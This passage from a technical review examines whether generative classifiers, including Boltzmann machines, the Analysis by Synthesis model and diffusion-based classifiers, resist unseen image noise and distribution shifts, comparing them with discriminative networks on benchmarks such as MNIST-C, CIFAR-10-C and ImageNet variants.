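The two repairs together raised the error on clean digits from 1.03% to 1.24%, or 21 more mistakes in 10,000. Most of the increase came from the local connections. Denoising added a little because the second RBM models all ten digits together, so a more probable set of activations may belong to a different digit.

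Denoising lowered the error on blocks only from 21.84% to 19.09%, still more than twice the error of the networks trained on blocks. When Tang and Eliasmith gave the procedure the block's location, the error fell to 10%, so much of the difficulty lies in finding the corrupted units. One likely reason is that step 3 tests units one at a time. Under a solid block, neighbouring units are corrupted together, and each may look plausible given the others.

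Denoising is also slow, taking about one second per image in Tang's Matlab program. He also tested it on digits pasted over noisy backgrounds, where the error was 4.48%, compared with 6.73% for an earlier DBN. This result is weaker evidence of how the method handles unseen noise, because he first adjusted the bottom layer using training digits with similar backgrounds.

### Later work with Boltzmann machines

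Ranzato and colleagues used a DBN to recognise facial expressions in partly hidden faces. They gave the model the locations of the missing pixels. It passed the image up through its layers and back down, replaced only the missing pixels with its reconstruction, and repeated this a few times before classifying the face. It generally did better than standard classifiers that filled the gaps by interpolation. *Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2025) uses the same kind of refilling to reconstruct half-hidden pictures of clothing with an RBM of only ten hidden units.

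A model can also learn where the corruption is. Tang, Salakhutdinov and Hinton, in *Robust Boltzmann Machines for Recognition and Denoising*, gave every pixel a clean value v_i, an observed value ṽ_i and a switch s_i, and added this term to the energy:

½ (γ_i² / σ_i²) s_i (v_i − ṽ_i)²

When s_i = 1, the clean value must stay close to the observed one. When s_i = 0, the term vanishes, and the model can fill in the pixel from what it has learned about faces. A second RBM learns which switches tend to be off together, and so learns the shapes of the objects that cover faces.

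On photographs of 114 people, this model identified 84.5% of faces with sunglasses and 80.7% of faces with scarves, compared with 61.7% and 32.9% for an ordinary RBM. Tang and colleagues had trained one version on pictures with sunglasses and another on pictures with scarves, so these occlusions were not unseen. Learning the shape of the corruption improved the restoration of faces behind blocks by about 2 decibels over a version whose settings they chose by hand, but made no clear difference with random noise.

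Cho (2013), in *Boltzmann Machines and Denoising Autoencoders for Image Denoising*, tested how well models restore images without any information about the type or level of noise. He trained Boltzmann machines on small patches of clean photographs and compared them with denoising autoencoders, which learn to undo noise added during training, here weak Gaussian noise and blacked-out pixels. The table gives the quality of the restored pictures in decibels under strong noise (σ = 0.4 for Gaussian noise, p = 40% for salt-and-pepper). Higher is better, and 20 decibels corresponds to a typical pixel error of 0.1.

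| Method | Gaussian: aerial photos | Gaussian: textures | Gaussian: mixed | Salt-and-pepper: aerial photos | Salt-and-pepper: textures | Salt-and-pepper: mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple smoothing filter | 15.7 | 15.5 | 15.9 | 16.3 | 14.9 | 15.3 |
| Denoising autoencoder, four hidden layers | 20.8 | 18.7 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 17.2 | 19.0 |
| Boltzmann machine, two hidden layers | 22.3 | 18.7 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 16.5 | 17.5 |

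Cho concluded that Boltzmann machines are more robust to strong noise. These figures clearly support that only for Gaussian noise on aerial photographs, and the autoencoder did better on two of the three salt-and-pepper sets. But among models with one hidden layer, the Boltzmann machine did best on all six sets. The result is respectable for models trained without noise, but every picture went through the smoothing filter first, and Cho measured how well the models restored images, not how well they recognized them.

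His models transferred from small photographs of animals and vehicles to aerial views and textures, probably because small patches of most photographs are similar. But an RBM can fail completely when the picture itself is unfamiliar. In *Encoding of musical structures in hidden units of restricted Boltzmann machines* (2025), an RBM trained on piano rolls, which show musical notes as marks on a grid, turned clean MNIST digits into something like noise.

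## Do classifiers built from variational autoencoders resist unseen noise?

Tang and Eliasmith's network coped with random white pixels only when it used a model of clean digits at test time. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) built a classifier around that idea in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*. For each digit, their model, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), finds the closest match to the input image that it can generate, and then it compares the matches. After training on clean digits alone, it withstood about twice as much Gaussian noise as an ordinary convolutional network and about four times as many salt-and-pepper pixels. But its average accuracy on MNIST-C's fifteen corruptions was 81.4%, compared with 90.7% for an ordinary network.

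### Ten decoders and a search

ABS consists of ten variational autoencoders (VAEs), one for each digit. The VAE for class y trains only on images of that digit. Its decoder G_y turns eight latent variables z into an image, and p(x|z, y) is a normal distribution around that image with a fixed variance v for every pixel. Training uses an encoder in the usual way, but ABS drops the encoder at test time and computes this score for each class:

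ℓ_y(x) = max_z [ log p(x|z, y) − KL( N(z, σ_q²) ‖ N(0, 1) ) ]

This is the evidence lower bound with two changes. The best z that a search can find replaces the encoder's estimate, and the reconstruction term uses that single z instead of an average over many, so the score only approximates a lower bound on log p(x|y). RCN also scores an interpretation by its single best setting. Because the width σ_q is fixed, the KL term equals half the squared length of z plus a constant. Without the constants, the score is

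ℓ_y(x) = max_z [ −‖x − G_y(z)‖² / 2v − ‖z‖² / 2 ]

A class therefore scores well if its decoder can draw something close to the image without using unusual latent values. To classify an image, ABS goes through these steps:

1. For each class, try 8,000 random values of z and keep the one with the best score.
2. Improve that z with 50 gradient steps.
3. Choose the class with the highest score.

The random starting points reduce the risk that the gradient steps will end at a poor local solution.

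ABS also changes how scores become probabilities. An ordinary softmax can give one class a probability near 100% even when the image fits none of them. ABS adds a small constant η to every class:

p(y|x) = (exp(α ℓ_y) + η) / Σ_c (exp(α ℓ_c) + η)

If all the exponentials are tiny compared with η, every digit gets a probability of about 10%. Adding η doesn't change which digit is most probable. To test the effect, Schott and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it to raise a model's confidence in a chosen digit. The convolutional networks became highly confident about unrecognisable images, but ABS did not. Adding η to an ordinary network's softmax didn't produce the same improvement.

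### How far a small change can move the scores

Let r be the distance from a clean image to the best drawing of the correct class, and d the distance to the nearest drawing that any wrong class can produce. Distance here is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. Now change the image by an amount of size ε. The old drawing of the correct class is still available and is at most r + ε away, so the correct class's score falls by at most

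(2rε + ε²) / 2v

Every drawing of a wrong class is still at least d − ε away, which limits how much a wrong class can gain. The full bound includes the penalties on z, but for clean digits the distances matter most. Without the penalties, the correct class is sure to stay ahead as long as r + ε is less than d − ε, or

ε < (d − r) / 2

For example, if r is 3 and d is 5, no change smaller than 1 can alter the label.

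Schott and colleagues calculated an average guaranteed size of 0.69 for MNIST's test digits. The best earlier figure they cite is 0.48, for a network with 99% accuracy. Their calculation assumes that the search finds the closest drawing in each class, so the guarantee may not hold if the search misses it.

A guarantee of 0.69 covers very little noise. Turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1, which exceeds it. Before clipping, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has a typical size of 28σ on a 784-pixel image, so 0.69 corresponds to a σ of about 0.025. The weakest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a σ of 0.08.

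ABS withstands much stronger random noise than this because random noise rarely points towards a wrong answer. Adding noise δ changes the squared distance to a drawing G as follows:

‖x + δ − G‖² = ‖x − G‖² + 2δ·(x − G) + ‖δ‖²

The last term is the same for every drawing, so it doesn't affect the choice of class. The middle term sums many random positive and negative contributions, which mostly cancel. In the earlier example with distances of 3 and 5, the correct drawing leads by 25 − 9 = 16. If the two drawings are 5 apart, noise with σ = 0.4 typically changes this lead by only 4, even though the noise has a total size of about 11. An attacker can erase the lead with a change of size 1.6 by aiming it straight from the correct drawing towards the wrong one.

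The decoders also have only eight latent variables, so they can change a digit only slightly to fit the specks. Clipping weakens the argument a little, because on a black background it removes the negative half of the noise and makes the background brighter on average.

### Random noise and deliberate attacks

Schott and colleagues compared ABS with an ordinary convolutional network, a network that Madry and colleagues had trained against adversarial attacks, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training digit. They also tested Binary ABS, which first rounds every pixel to black or white. The table gives each model's accuracy on unaltered images and the size of change that reduces its accuracy to 50%.

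| Test | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | Nearest neighbour | ABS | Binary ABS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy | 99.1% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Gaussian noise, total size | 5.2 | 5.4 | not reached | 10.9 | 5.6 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, pixels changed | 44 | 13.5 | 161 | 182.5 | 158.5 |
| Attack limiting total size (L2) | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
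| Attack limiting the change to any one pixel (L∞) | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Attack limiting the number of pixels changed (L0) | 9 | 4 | 10 | 22 | 36 |

Salt-and-pepper noise had to change 23% of the pixels to bring ABS down to 50% accuracy, compared with 6% for the ordinary network and 2% for the adversarially trained one. ABS's advantage was mostly at high noise levels. With 12 pixels changed, ABS had 95% accuracy and the ordinary network 91%. With Gaussian noise of size 1.5, ABS had 98% and the ordinary network 96%.

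The nearest-neighbour classifier's performance counts against a purely generative explanation of ABS's resistance to random noise. It has no decoder or latent variables, but it did almost as well as ABS on salt-and-pepper noise and better on Gaussian noise, which never reduced its accuracy to half. Both classifiers compare the whole image with clean digits, pixel by pixel, and this may account for much of ABS's resistance to random noise. However, ABS makes about a third as many errors on clean digits as the nearest-neighbour classifier and is more resistant to all three kinds of attack.

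ABS did best against attacks that limited the total size of the change. But when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3, its accuracy fell to 8%, compared with 88% for the adversarially trained network and 77% for Binary ABS. Much of Binary ABS's robustness to this attack comes from rounding the pixels, since an ordinary network trained and tested on rounded pixels was still 64% accurate.

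Attacks usually follow a classifier's gradient, and ABS's search prevents an attacker from computing it directly. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this might give ABS an unfair advantage, so they estimated gradients numerically and designed an attack for ABS, which moves the image towards the best drawing of the most likely wrong class in steps of 1%. On its own, that attack needed a median change of size 2.7 to fool ABS, so it was no stronger than the other attacks combined, though stronger attacks may exist. Many of the images that fooled ABS looked like something between two digits. The adversarially trained network is another case where resistance to attacks did not carry over to noise, because salt-and-pepper noise defeated it with fewer than a third of the pixels needed to defeat the ordinary network.

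### ABS on MNIST-C

Mu and Gilmer independently tested ABS on a wider range of corruptions. The table compares ABS with Mu and Gilmer's ordinary network and with the network that Rusak and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise, which is not one of MNIST-C's fifteen corruptions. Rusak's team included Schott but did not test ABS. The rows run from ABS's biggest lead over the ordinary network to its biggest deficit.

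| Corruption | ABS | Ordinary network | Network trained on Gaussian noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zigzag | 96.2% | 91.8% | 96% |
| Impulse noise | 97.1% | 95.2% | 99% |
| Brightness | 98.1% | 97.3% | 98% |
| Dotted line | 98.5% | 98.1% | 99% |
| Shear | 97.5% | 97.7% | 98% |
| Shot noise | 97.3% | 98.3% | 99% |
| Rotation | 91.7% | 93.7% | 93% |
| Spatter | 95.2% | 97.8% | 99% |
| Glass blur | 90.6% | 94.0% | 98% |
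| Canny edges | 62.8% | 67.2% | 78% |
| Translation | 50.2% | 56.3% | 56% |
| Scaling | 86.2% | 96.0% | 95% |
| Motion blur | 82.5% | 93.7% | 97% |
| Fog | 52.1% | 91.7% | 91% |
| Stripe | 24.4% | 91.5% | 91% |
| Mean | 81.4% | 90.7% | 92.4% |

ABS beat the ordinary network on only four of MNIST-C's fifteen corruptions. Of the two that are noise in the narrow sense, it did slightly better on impulse noise and slightly worse on shot noise. This is compatible with the much larger advantage Schott and colleagues found on salt-and-pepper noise, because MNIST-C's noise is mild enough for the ordinary network to keep at least 95% accuracy.

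Stripe and fog account for about three quarters of ABS's overall deficit. Without them, ABS would average 88.0% and the ordinary network 90.5%. ABS cannot represent the inverted stripe, which isn't part of any digit. Each decoder must either draw the white pixels or be penalized for every one it leaves out, so a wrong digit with more ink in the middle can score higher than the right one. RCN, unlike ABS, has a variable that can attribute missing pixels to an object in front.

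Random contributions cancel when the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, but not when it forms a large pattern, such as the stripe or the uneven haze of fog. This explanation is incomplete, because ABS had 98.1% accuracy on brightened images. Extra brightness should also have caused trouble, since a lighter image favours digits with more ink.

The images that ABS generates probably also explain its weakness on scaling and translation. Its decoders were trained on centred digits of the usual size, and nothing in the model moves or resizes their output. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, but the ordinary network still did poorly on translated digits.

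ABS compares least favourably with the ordinary network trained on Gaussian noise. To the nearest percentage point, that network equalled or beat ABS on all fifteen MNIST-C corruptions, and it needs only one forward pass per image. ABS was trained without noise, however, so its results on zigzags and impulse noise are still evidence that a generative classifier can handle some unseen corruptions.

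### Why ABS drops the encoder

Noise can mislead a VAE's encoder because training on clean images does not teach it what to output for noisy ones. The encoder in ABS has four convolutional layers with the same filter sizes and strides as the ordinary network in Schott and colleagues' comparison, so there is little reason to expect noise to mislead it less than that network.

An encoder error can cause a misclassification even when the decoder for the correct class could produce the closest match. Suppose that decoder can produce an image at a distance of 3 from the input, while the best match from any wrong class is at a distance of 5. If noise makes the encoder output a z that decodes to an image 6 away, the classifier picks the wrong class. ABS avoids this error by searching with the decoder, decoding each candidate z and comparing the result with the input.

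Schott and colleagues did not report results for ABS with the encoder left in, so their tests don't measure how much the search contributes. Li and Han (2022), in *Learning Sparse Latent Representations for Generator Model*, come closer to doing so. They trained a generator for MNIST with no encoder at all, in training or afterwards. For each image, it starts with all 200 latent variables at zero and takes 30 steps of this form:

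z ← z − (s²/2) ∂/∂z [ ‖x − G(z)‖² / 2v − log p(z) ]

Here s sets the step size. The first term in the brackets pulls the drawing towards the image. The second comes from a prior that mixes a wide normal distribution with a narrow one around zero:

p(z) = α N(0, 1) + (1 − α) N(0, 0.1)

Training gradually lowers α from 1 to about 0.01. The narrow part then pushes each latent variable towards zero unless that variable helps to reproduce the image, so most variables end up near zero and the representation becomes sparse.

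Li and Han tested the model on noise by adding Gaussian noise to the test digits, finding z for each noisy digit, and decoding z into a cleaned-up image. A small classifier trained on MNIST's training digits then labelled that image. The table compares five generative models used this way.

| Model | How it finds z | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variational sparse coding | encoder | 72.4% | 57.9% | 53.5% |
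| β-VAE | encoder | 72.3% | 62.1% | 59.5% |
| Alternating back-propagation | search | 74.2% | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| Short-run inference | search | 78.8% | 74.2% | 68.2% |
| Li and Han's sparse model | search | 82.2% | 75.5% | 71.5% |

Judging by Li and Han's figures, their model's robustness comes at least as much from the search as from sparsity, which is the explanation they give. Short-run inference, which isn't sparse, beat the better of the two encoder models by 6 to 12 points, and sparsity added only another 1 to 3. Variational sparse coding, which is sparse but uses an encoder, did poorly.

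Alternating back-propagation also searches, but it fell behind β-VAE at the two higher noise levels, possibly because during training it continues each search from where the last one stopped, which it can't do for a new test image. Its accuracy was higher at σ = 0.7 than at 0.5, which is odd for an average of five runs and suggests that small differences in this table mean little.

Li and Han did not test a convolutional network on the noisy digits, so these results don't show whether any of the five models is more robust than one. The models are also not generative classifiers in the strict sense, because they clean up the image and a discriminative classifier chooses the label.

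### The cost of searching

With ten classes, ABS tries 80,000 random values of z and takes 500 gradient steps to classify each image, instead of making a single forward pass. A program could decode one fixed set of random values in advance and reuse the decoded images for every input, but it would still have to repeat the gradient steps for each input.

The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the same procedure would try 8 million values of z for each photograph. The procedure also depends on having few latent variables. In eight dimensions, 8,000 points roughly match a grid with three values for each variable. A grid that coarse over 128 latent variables would need about 10⁶¹ points. Li and Han's search doesn't use random points and has a single generator for all ten digits, so its 30 steps take far less computation, but it is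 more likely to stop at a poor solution.

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, make the cost their main criticism of ABS. Their own method, deep Bayes, keeps the encoder and corrects its estimates. For each class c, the encoder proposes K = 10 values of z, and the class's score is

log (1/K) Σ_k [ p(x, z_k, c) / q(z_k|x, c) ]

This is importance sampling, which weights each proposal by how well it explains the image and the class, divided by how likely the encoder was to propose it. With enough samples, the score approaches the exact joint log-probability of the image and class, even if the encoder is inaccurate. With only ten, a very inaccurate encoder may propose nothing near the right z, and reweighting can't correct that. For ten classes, the method needs 100 samples per image instead of 80,000, but it loses some of ABS's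 protection against encoder errors.

### From digits to natural images

Li and colleagues compared four generative classifiers with three that used similar networks but modelled the label more directly. In general, the generative ones withstood adversarial attacks better, both on MNIST and on photographs of aeroplanes and frogs. How the model connects its variables also mattered. The most robust version was one in which the latent variables produce the image and the label separately:

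p(x, y, z) = p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z)

When an attack could change each pixel of the photographs by up to 0.05, this version was 83.9% accurate, and the other three generative classifiers were 67% to 68% accurate. ABS has a different structure, in which the label directly helps determine the image. Li and colleagues did not test random noise, so these figures are only indirect evidence about unseen corruptions.

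The generative classifiers were less accurate on clean photographs. They identified 89% to 92% of the aeroplanes and frogs, compared with 95% to 96% for the more discriminative versions and 97% for a Bayesian neural network. The difference was much bigger on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs that includes the aeroplanes and frogs. Two of the generative classifiers scored below 50%, Schott and colleagues' preliminary version of ABS scored 54%, and a much deeper generative model scored 72.4%. The convolutional network VGG16 scored 93.6%.

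One likely reason is that these models measure error by squared differences between pixels, which Li and colleagues suggest suit natural images poorly. A small pixel difference between two digits usually means their shapes are similar, but in a photograph, moving the texture of grass or fur by one pixel can change thousands of values without changing the object. A decoder therefore reduces its error more by matching the background and overall colour than by reproducing the features that identify a frog.

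A generative classifier can also reject an image instead of classifying it. This would be useful if it can't identify a noisy image but can detect that the image is unusual. Li and colleagues reject an image when −log p(x) exceeds a threshold, set to reject 5% of clean training images. On MNIST, this test and a similar one using log p(x, y) caught attacks that changed pixels by 0.3 or more. On the aeroplanes and frogs, both tests missed attacks with visible changes of 0.1. The model had evidently assigned high probability to images unlike its training photographs, much as Tang's Boltzmann machine did with a completely black image.

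Li and colleagues trained their generative classifiers on VGG16's internal features instead of on pixels to recover accuracy on CIFAR-10. This raised accuracy on clean images to about 90%, and the combined models withstood attacks better than VGG16 alone. Features from the ninth convolutional layer gave more protection than those from a later layer. But using VGG16's features brings back the weakness that ABS removed by dropping its encoder, because any noise in the photograph passes through a feedforward convolutional network before it reaches the generative model.

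## Does the advantage of generative classifiers hold on photographs?

Generative classifiers can now label photographs about as accurately as convolutional networks. Schott and colleagues' early model scored 54% on CIFAR-10. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) reports 95.0% for a type of diffusion model, compared with 95.4% for an ordinary convolutional network. The diffusion model was far more accurate than that network under pixel noise, but less accurate under other corruptions, such as blur and weather effects. Its lead on noise is hard to interpret because diffusion models learn by removing Gaussian noise from images, so pixel noise is not wholly new to them.

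### Classifying an image by denoising it

During training, a diffusion model receives images mixed with Gaussian noise and learns to predict the noise. Many of these models also receive a label or written description of each image, so that people can later request particular pictures. The right description should make the noise slightly easier to predict. If a noisy picture shows a cat, the description "a photo of a cat" helps the model separate fur from noise, while "a photo of a truck" does not.

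Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, use this to classify an image x:

1. Draw a noise level t between 1 and 1,000 and a pattern ε of Gaussian noise.
2. Mix the noise into the image: x_t = √ᾱ_t x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε. The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises.
3. For each label c, have the model predict the noise, ε_θ(x_t, c), and record the squared error.
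4. Repeat with many draws, average the errors for each label, and pick the label with the smallest average.

As a formula, the chosen label is

ŷ = argmin_c E_{t,ε} [ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖² ]

The negative of the average error approximates, up to a constant, the evidence lower bound on log p(x|c). Classifiers built from variational autoencoders use the same kind of bound. The exact bound gives some noise levels more weight than others, but Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues weight them equally. This follows Bayes' rule less closely but worked better, raising one model's accuracy on ImageNet from 71.6% to 77.5%.

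The error depends much more on the particular draw of noise than on the label, so comparing labels on separate draws takes a huge number of draws. Testing every label on the same draws cancels most of this variation. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini, 2023) found that this cut the number of draws about a hundredfold, and that discarding unlikely labels early saved another factor of 8 to 10.

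Even with such savings, Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues needed 18 seconds on a graphics card to assign a pet to one of 37 breeds, and about 1,000 seconds to classify one ImageNet photograph. Using a fast discriminative model to shortlist 20 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes cut the second time to 150 seconds and slightly improved accuracy.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Zero-Shot Generative Classification*, cut the time to 0.03 seconds with a different method. They generate 240 pictures of each class in advance, pass them through an image encoder called DINOv2, and fit a Gaussian distribution to each class's features. To classify a new image, they encode it once and choose the class whose distribution best fits its features. This method was 71.4% accurate on ImageNet, but unlike the slower method, it doesn't use denoising to compare labels. Its feedforward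 encoder processes the new image with any noise still in it, so results on the slower method's robustness may not apply.

### Effective robustness

Classifiers that do well on ordinary photographs usually do well on unusual ones too. To correct for this, researchers take many discriminative classifiers, plot their accuracy on a shifted test set against their accuracy on the standard one, and fit a line L through the points. A classifier's effective robustness is its height above that line:

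effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − L(accuracy on standard images)

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues measured the advantage of generative classifiers using a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet, at two image sizes. They compared it with discriminative models trained on the same photographs, including a vision transformer, ViT-B/16.

| Test set | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/16 | Diffusion, 256 pixels | Diffusion, 512 pixels |
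| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 76.7% | 77.7% | 81.2% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.2% | 65.5% | 69.6% | 64.6% | 66.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 20.0% | 30.2% |
| ObjectNet | 36.4% | 39.1% | 39.9% | 32.1% | 33.9% |

On ImageNet-A, the diffusion classifier's effective robustness was 15 to 25 points. But ImageNet-A includes only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so that network scores zero. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may do better there simply because its mistakes are less like a ResNet-50's. The diffusion classifier had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set, or on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and places. On ObjectNet it was less accurate than the ResNet-50. All three test sets contain real photographs without added noise, so we can infer little from them about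 corruption.

### Against people and 52 other models

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, used Geirhos and colleagues' 17 sets of distorted pictures to test three large text-to-image models:

- Imagen, a diffusion model that works directly on pixels
- Stable Diffusion, which works on a compressed version of the picture
- Parti, which isn't a diffusion model and instead predicts the picture piece by piece, as a language model predicts words

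The table sets them beside some of the discriminative models. ViT-22B is a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters.

| Model | Type | Mean accuracy on the 17 sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-22B | discriminative, transformer | 83.7% |
| Noisy Student | discriminative, convolutional | 82.9% |
| Imagen | generative | 70.6% |
| ResNeXt-101, trained on 940 million pictures | discriminative, convolutional | 69.8% |
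| Stable Diffusion | generative | 68.9% |
| ResNet-50, trained on 940 million pictures | discriminative, convolutional | 67.7% |
| Parti | generative | about 58% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | discriminative, convolutional | 55.9% |

Imagen and Stable Diffusion were 13 to 15 points more accurate than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Almost all of that lead disappears when the ResNet-50 is also trained on a very large collection of images, and Noisy Student is well ahead of both. The generative models' scores are impressive because these models weren't trained as classifiers, but the scores don't show that generative modelling gives more robustness than training a convolutional network on more images.

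The three generative classifiers roughly matched people on most distortions. All three did much worse than people on rotated pictures, and Imagen also did much worse on high-pass pictures, which keep only fine detail. Of all the models, Imagen made mistakes most like people's, with an error consistency of 0.31, compared with 0.28 for the best discriminative model. Error consistency between people was still considerably higher.

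Shrinking the pictures may have helped Imagen cope with noise. Jaini and colleagues reduced the originals, which were 224 pixels wide, to 64 by 64 pixels for Imagen. If the shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, each new pixel combines about 12 old ones, which makes independent noise about 3.5 times weaker. A convolutional network given the same small pictures might also have done better on noise, but the study didn't test this.

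When Clark and Jaini shrank ImageNet photographs to 64 pixels across, Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 34.6%. At 32 pixels, it was 15.5%. Imagen scored 62.7% at 64 pixels, so photographs of that size still held enough information for a much higher score. Clark and Jaini suggest that Stable Diffusion did badly because it had trained only on high-resolution pictures. If so, a generative model failed on less detailed pictures for the same reason that convolutional networks fail on noise they were not trained on.

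### Noise that the model already knows

Pixel noise might be easy for a diffusion classifier because the classifier adds noise of its own. The strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of 0.38. If the classifier adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 on the same scale, the total is √(1² + 0.38²), or 1.07, because variances add. The model has trained on many pictures with about that much noise. It can't separate the original noise from the added noise, so its predictions get worse, but they should get worse by a similar amount under every label, and only the differences between labels affect the answer. The added noise also partly hides salt-and-pepper specks, which change a pixel by at most 1.

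This reasoning applies to models that work on pixels, such as Imagen. Stable Diffusion adds its noise after an encoder has compressed the picture. The encoder, a feedforward network, turns the pixel noise into a different disturbance, which may not look Gaussian.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested for the confound directly. Their classifier also learns by denoising, but it calculates the likelihood of an image without adding random noise. It moves the image x along a smooth path that ends in something like pure noise, x(T), and keeps track of how much the path stretches or squeezes the space around it:

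log p(x|y) = log p_T(x(T)) + ∫₀ᵀ ∇·f_θ(x(t), t, y) dt

Here f_θ is the direction of movement, which depends on the label y, and p_T is the Gaussian distribution at the end of the path. The classifier's accuracy was measured on a tenth of CIFAR-10-C, with and without the three noise corruptions. The last column of the table can be calculated from the two before it if the average covers the usual fifteen corruptions.

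| Classifier | Clean | All corruptions | Without noise | Noise only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 95.4% | 74.4% | 80.2% | about 51% |
| Generative classifier | 95.0% | 76.2% | 75.7% | about 78% |
| Convolutional network with AugMix | 95.8% | 89.1% | 90.5% | about 83% |

The generative classifier was about 27 points ahead of the ordinary network on noise and 4.5 points behind on everything else. If modelling images helped in general, it should have helped on blur and weather too, so these figures fit the view that the classifier's robustness comes from learning to denoise. The noise group includes impulse noise, which resembles the training noise much less than Gaussian noise does. Zimmermann and colleagues don't report the impulse noise score separately, so the lead could be mostly on the kinds of noise closer to the training noise.

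AugMix is the harder comparison for the generative classifier. The AugMix network seems to have done better even on noise, although its training includes none. When Zimmermann and colleagues trained their own model with stronger distortions, its average rose to about 83% in preliminary experiments, still 6 points behind AugMix.

### Giving a convolutional network the same noise

If exposure to noise explains the robustness of diffusion classifiers, a convolutional network trained on the same noise should share it. Jaini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with diffusion-style noise. For each picture they drew a number u between 0 and 1 and used

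x_noisy = √u x + √(1 − u) ε

They trained this network for 300 passes through the data instead of the usual 90, because the task was harder. The table gives its accuracy on the 17 sets and its shape bias, measured on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture, and people average 96% on it.

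| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Mean accuracy on the 17 sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 21% | 56% |
| Diffusion noise in training | 57% | 57% |
| Diffusion noise in training and at test time | 78% | 43% |

Training with noise made the network rely far more on shape but hardly changed its accuracy on distorted pictures. Adding noise to the test pictures as well made accuracy much worse. Exposure to noise therefore does not explain Imagen's and Stable Diffusion's lead across the 17 sets. Their much larger training sets are a more likely cause, given how well the ResNet-50 trained on 940 million pictures did.

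The control is less informative about noise itself, because Jaini and colleagues report this network's average over all 17 sets, which would barely change even with a large gain on uniform noise. The training was also very different from that of Rusak and colleagues, who fine-tuned on batches in which half the images were clean and the noise level was 0.5 for the rest. The diffusion-style training uses stronger noise than that, relative to the picture, about 80% of the time.

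Parti is a rough control because it is a large generative model that doesn't learn by removing Gaussian noise. On the 17 sets, it scored only about 2 points more than the standard ResNet-50 and more than 10 points less than the two diffusion models. That would make sense if denoising mattered more than generative modelling itself. But the comparison is only suggestive because, as Jaini and colleagues point out, the three generative models also differ in size, training data and image resolution.

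### Shifts without added noise

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, raise similar doubts about the earlier results. They suggest large generative models may have withstood artificial corruptions because they had extra training data, or because diffusion itself makes a model robust to perturbed inputs. They therefore trained generative and discriminative classifiers from scratch on the same data and tested them on realistic changes with no added noise.

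Three of their five tests measure accuracy on the worst group, the kind of example the classifier gets wrong most often. On CelebA, for instance, the classifier must tell whether a person is blond. The training set has very few blond men, so a network can do well by treating "man" as evidence against "blond", and then fail on blond men. Camelyon tests on images from a hospital that was not in the training data, and FMoW measures accuracy on the worst region, using images from dates not in the training data. The table also gives the best result from three methods designed to stop discriminative classifiers from relying on cues like the one in CelebA.

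| Test | Material | Standard discriminative training | Best special method | Generative classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | birds on misleading backgrounds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | faces | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | tissue slides | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | satellite images | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | online comments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

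The generative classifier did best on all five, though its lead on CelebA is negligible. On CivilComments it was much less accurate on ordinary test comments, at 79.8% compared with 90.6% for standard training. The CivilComments test uses text and a language model, so at least one of the gains did not come from diffusion.

The generative image classifiers relied on some outside data, because they used a pretrained encoder to compress the pictures. When Li, Kumar and Pathak replaced it with a simple linear compression fitted to each training set, accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still far above the discriminative methods, and accuracy on Camelyon's new hospital rose to 93.8%. Model size does not explain the results either. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the ResNet-50 had 26 million, but using the larger ResNet-152 didn't improve the discriminative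 results on Waterbirds.

In a preliminary experiment on CelebA alone, they also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs, which gave the discriminative side an advantage. Pretraining helped, but the network still had less effective robustness than the generative classifier trained from scratch. The experiment doesn't show how pretraining would change the other four results.

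These are the best results for generative classifiers on photographs, and the diffusion model's training on noisy images can't easily explain them. But they concern misleading cues in otherwise clean images. A classifier that doesn't rely on the background to identify a bird may still fail when the whole picture is grainy.

### Flow-based classifiers

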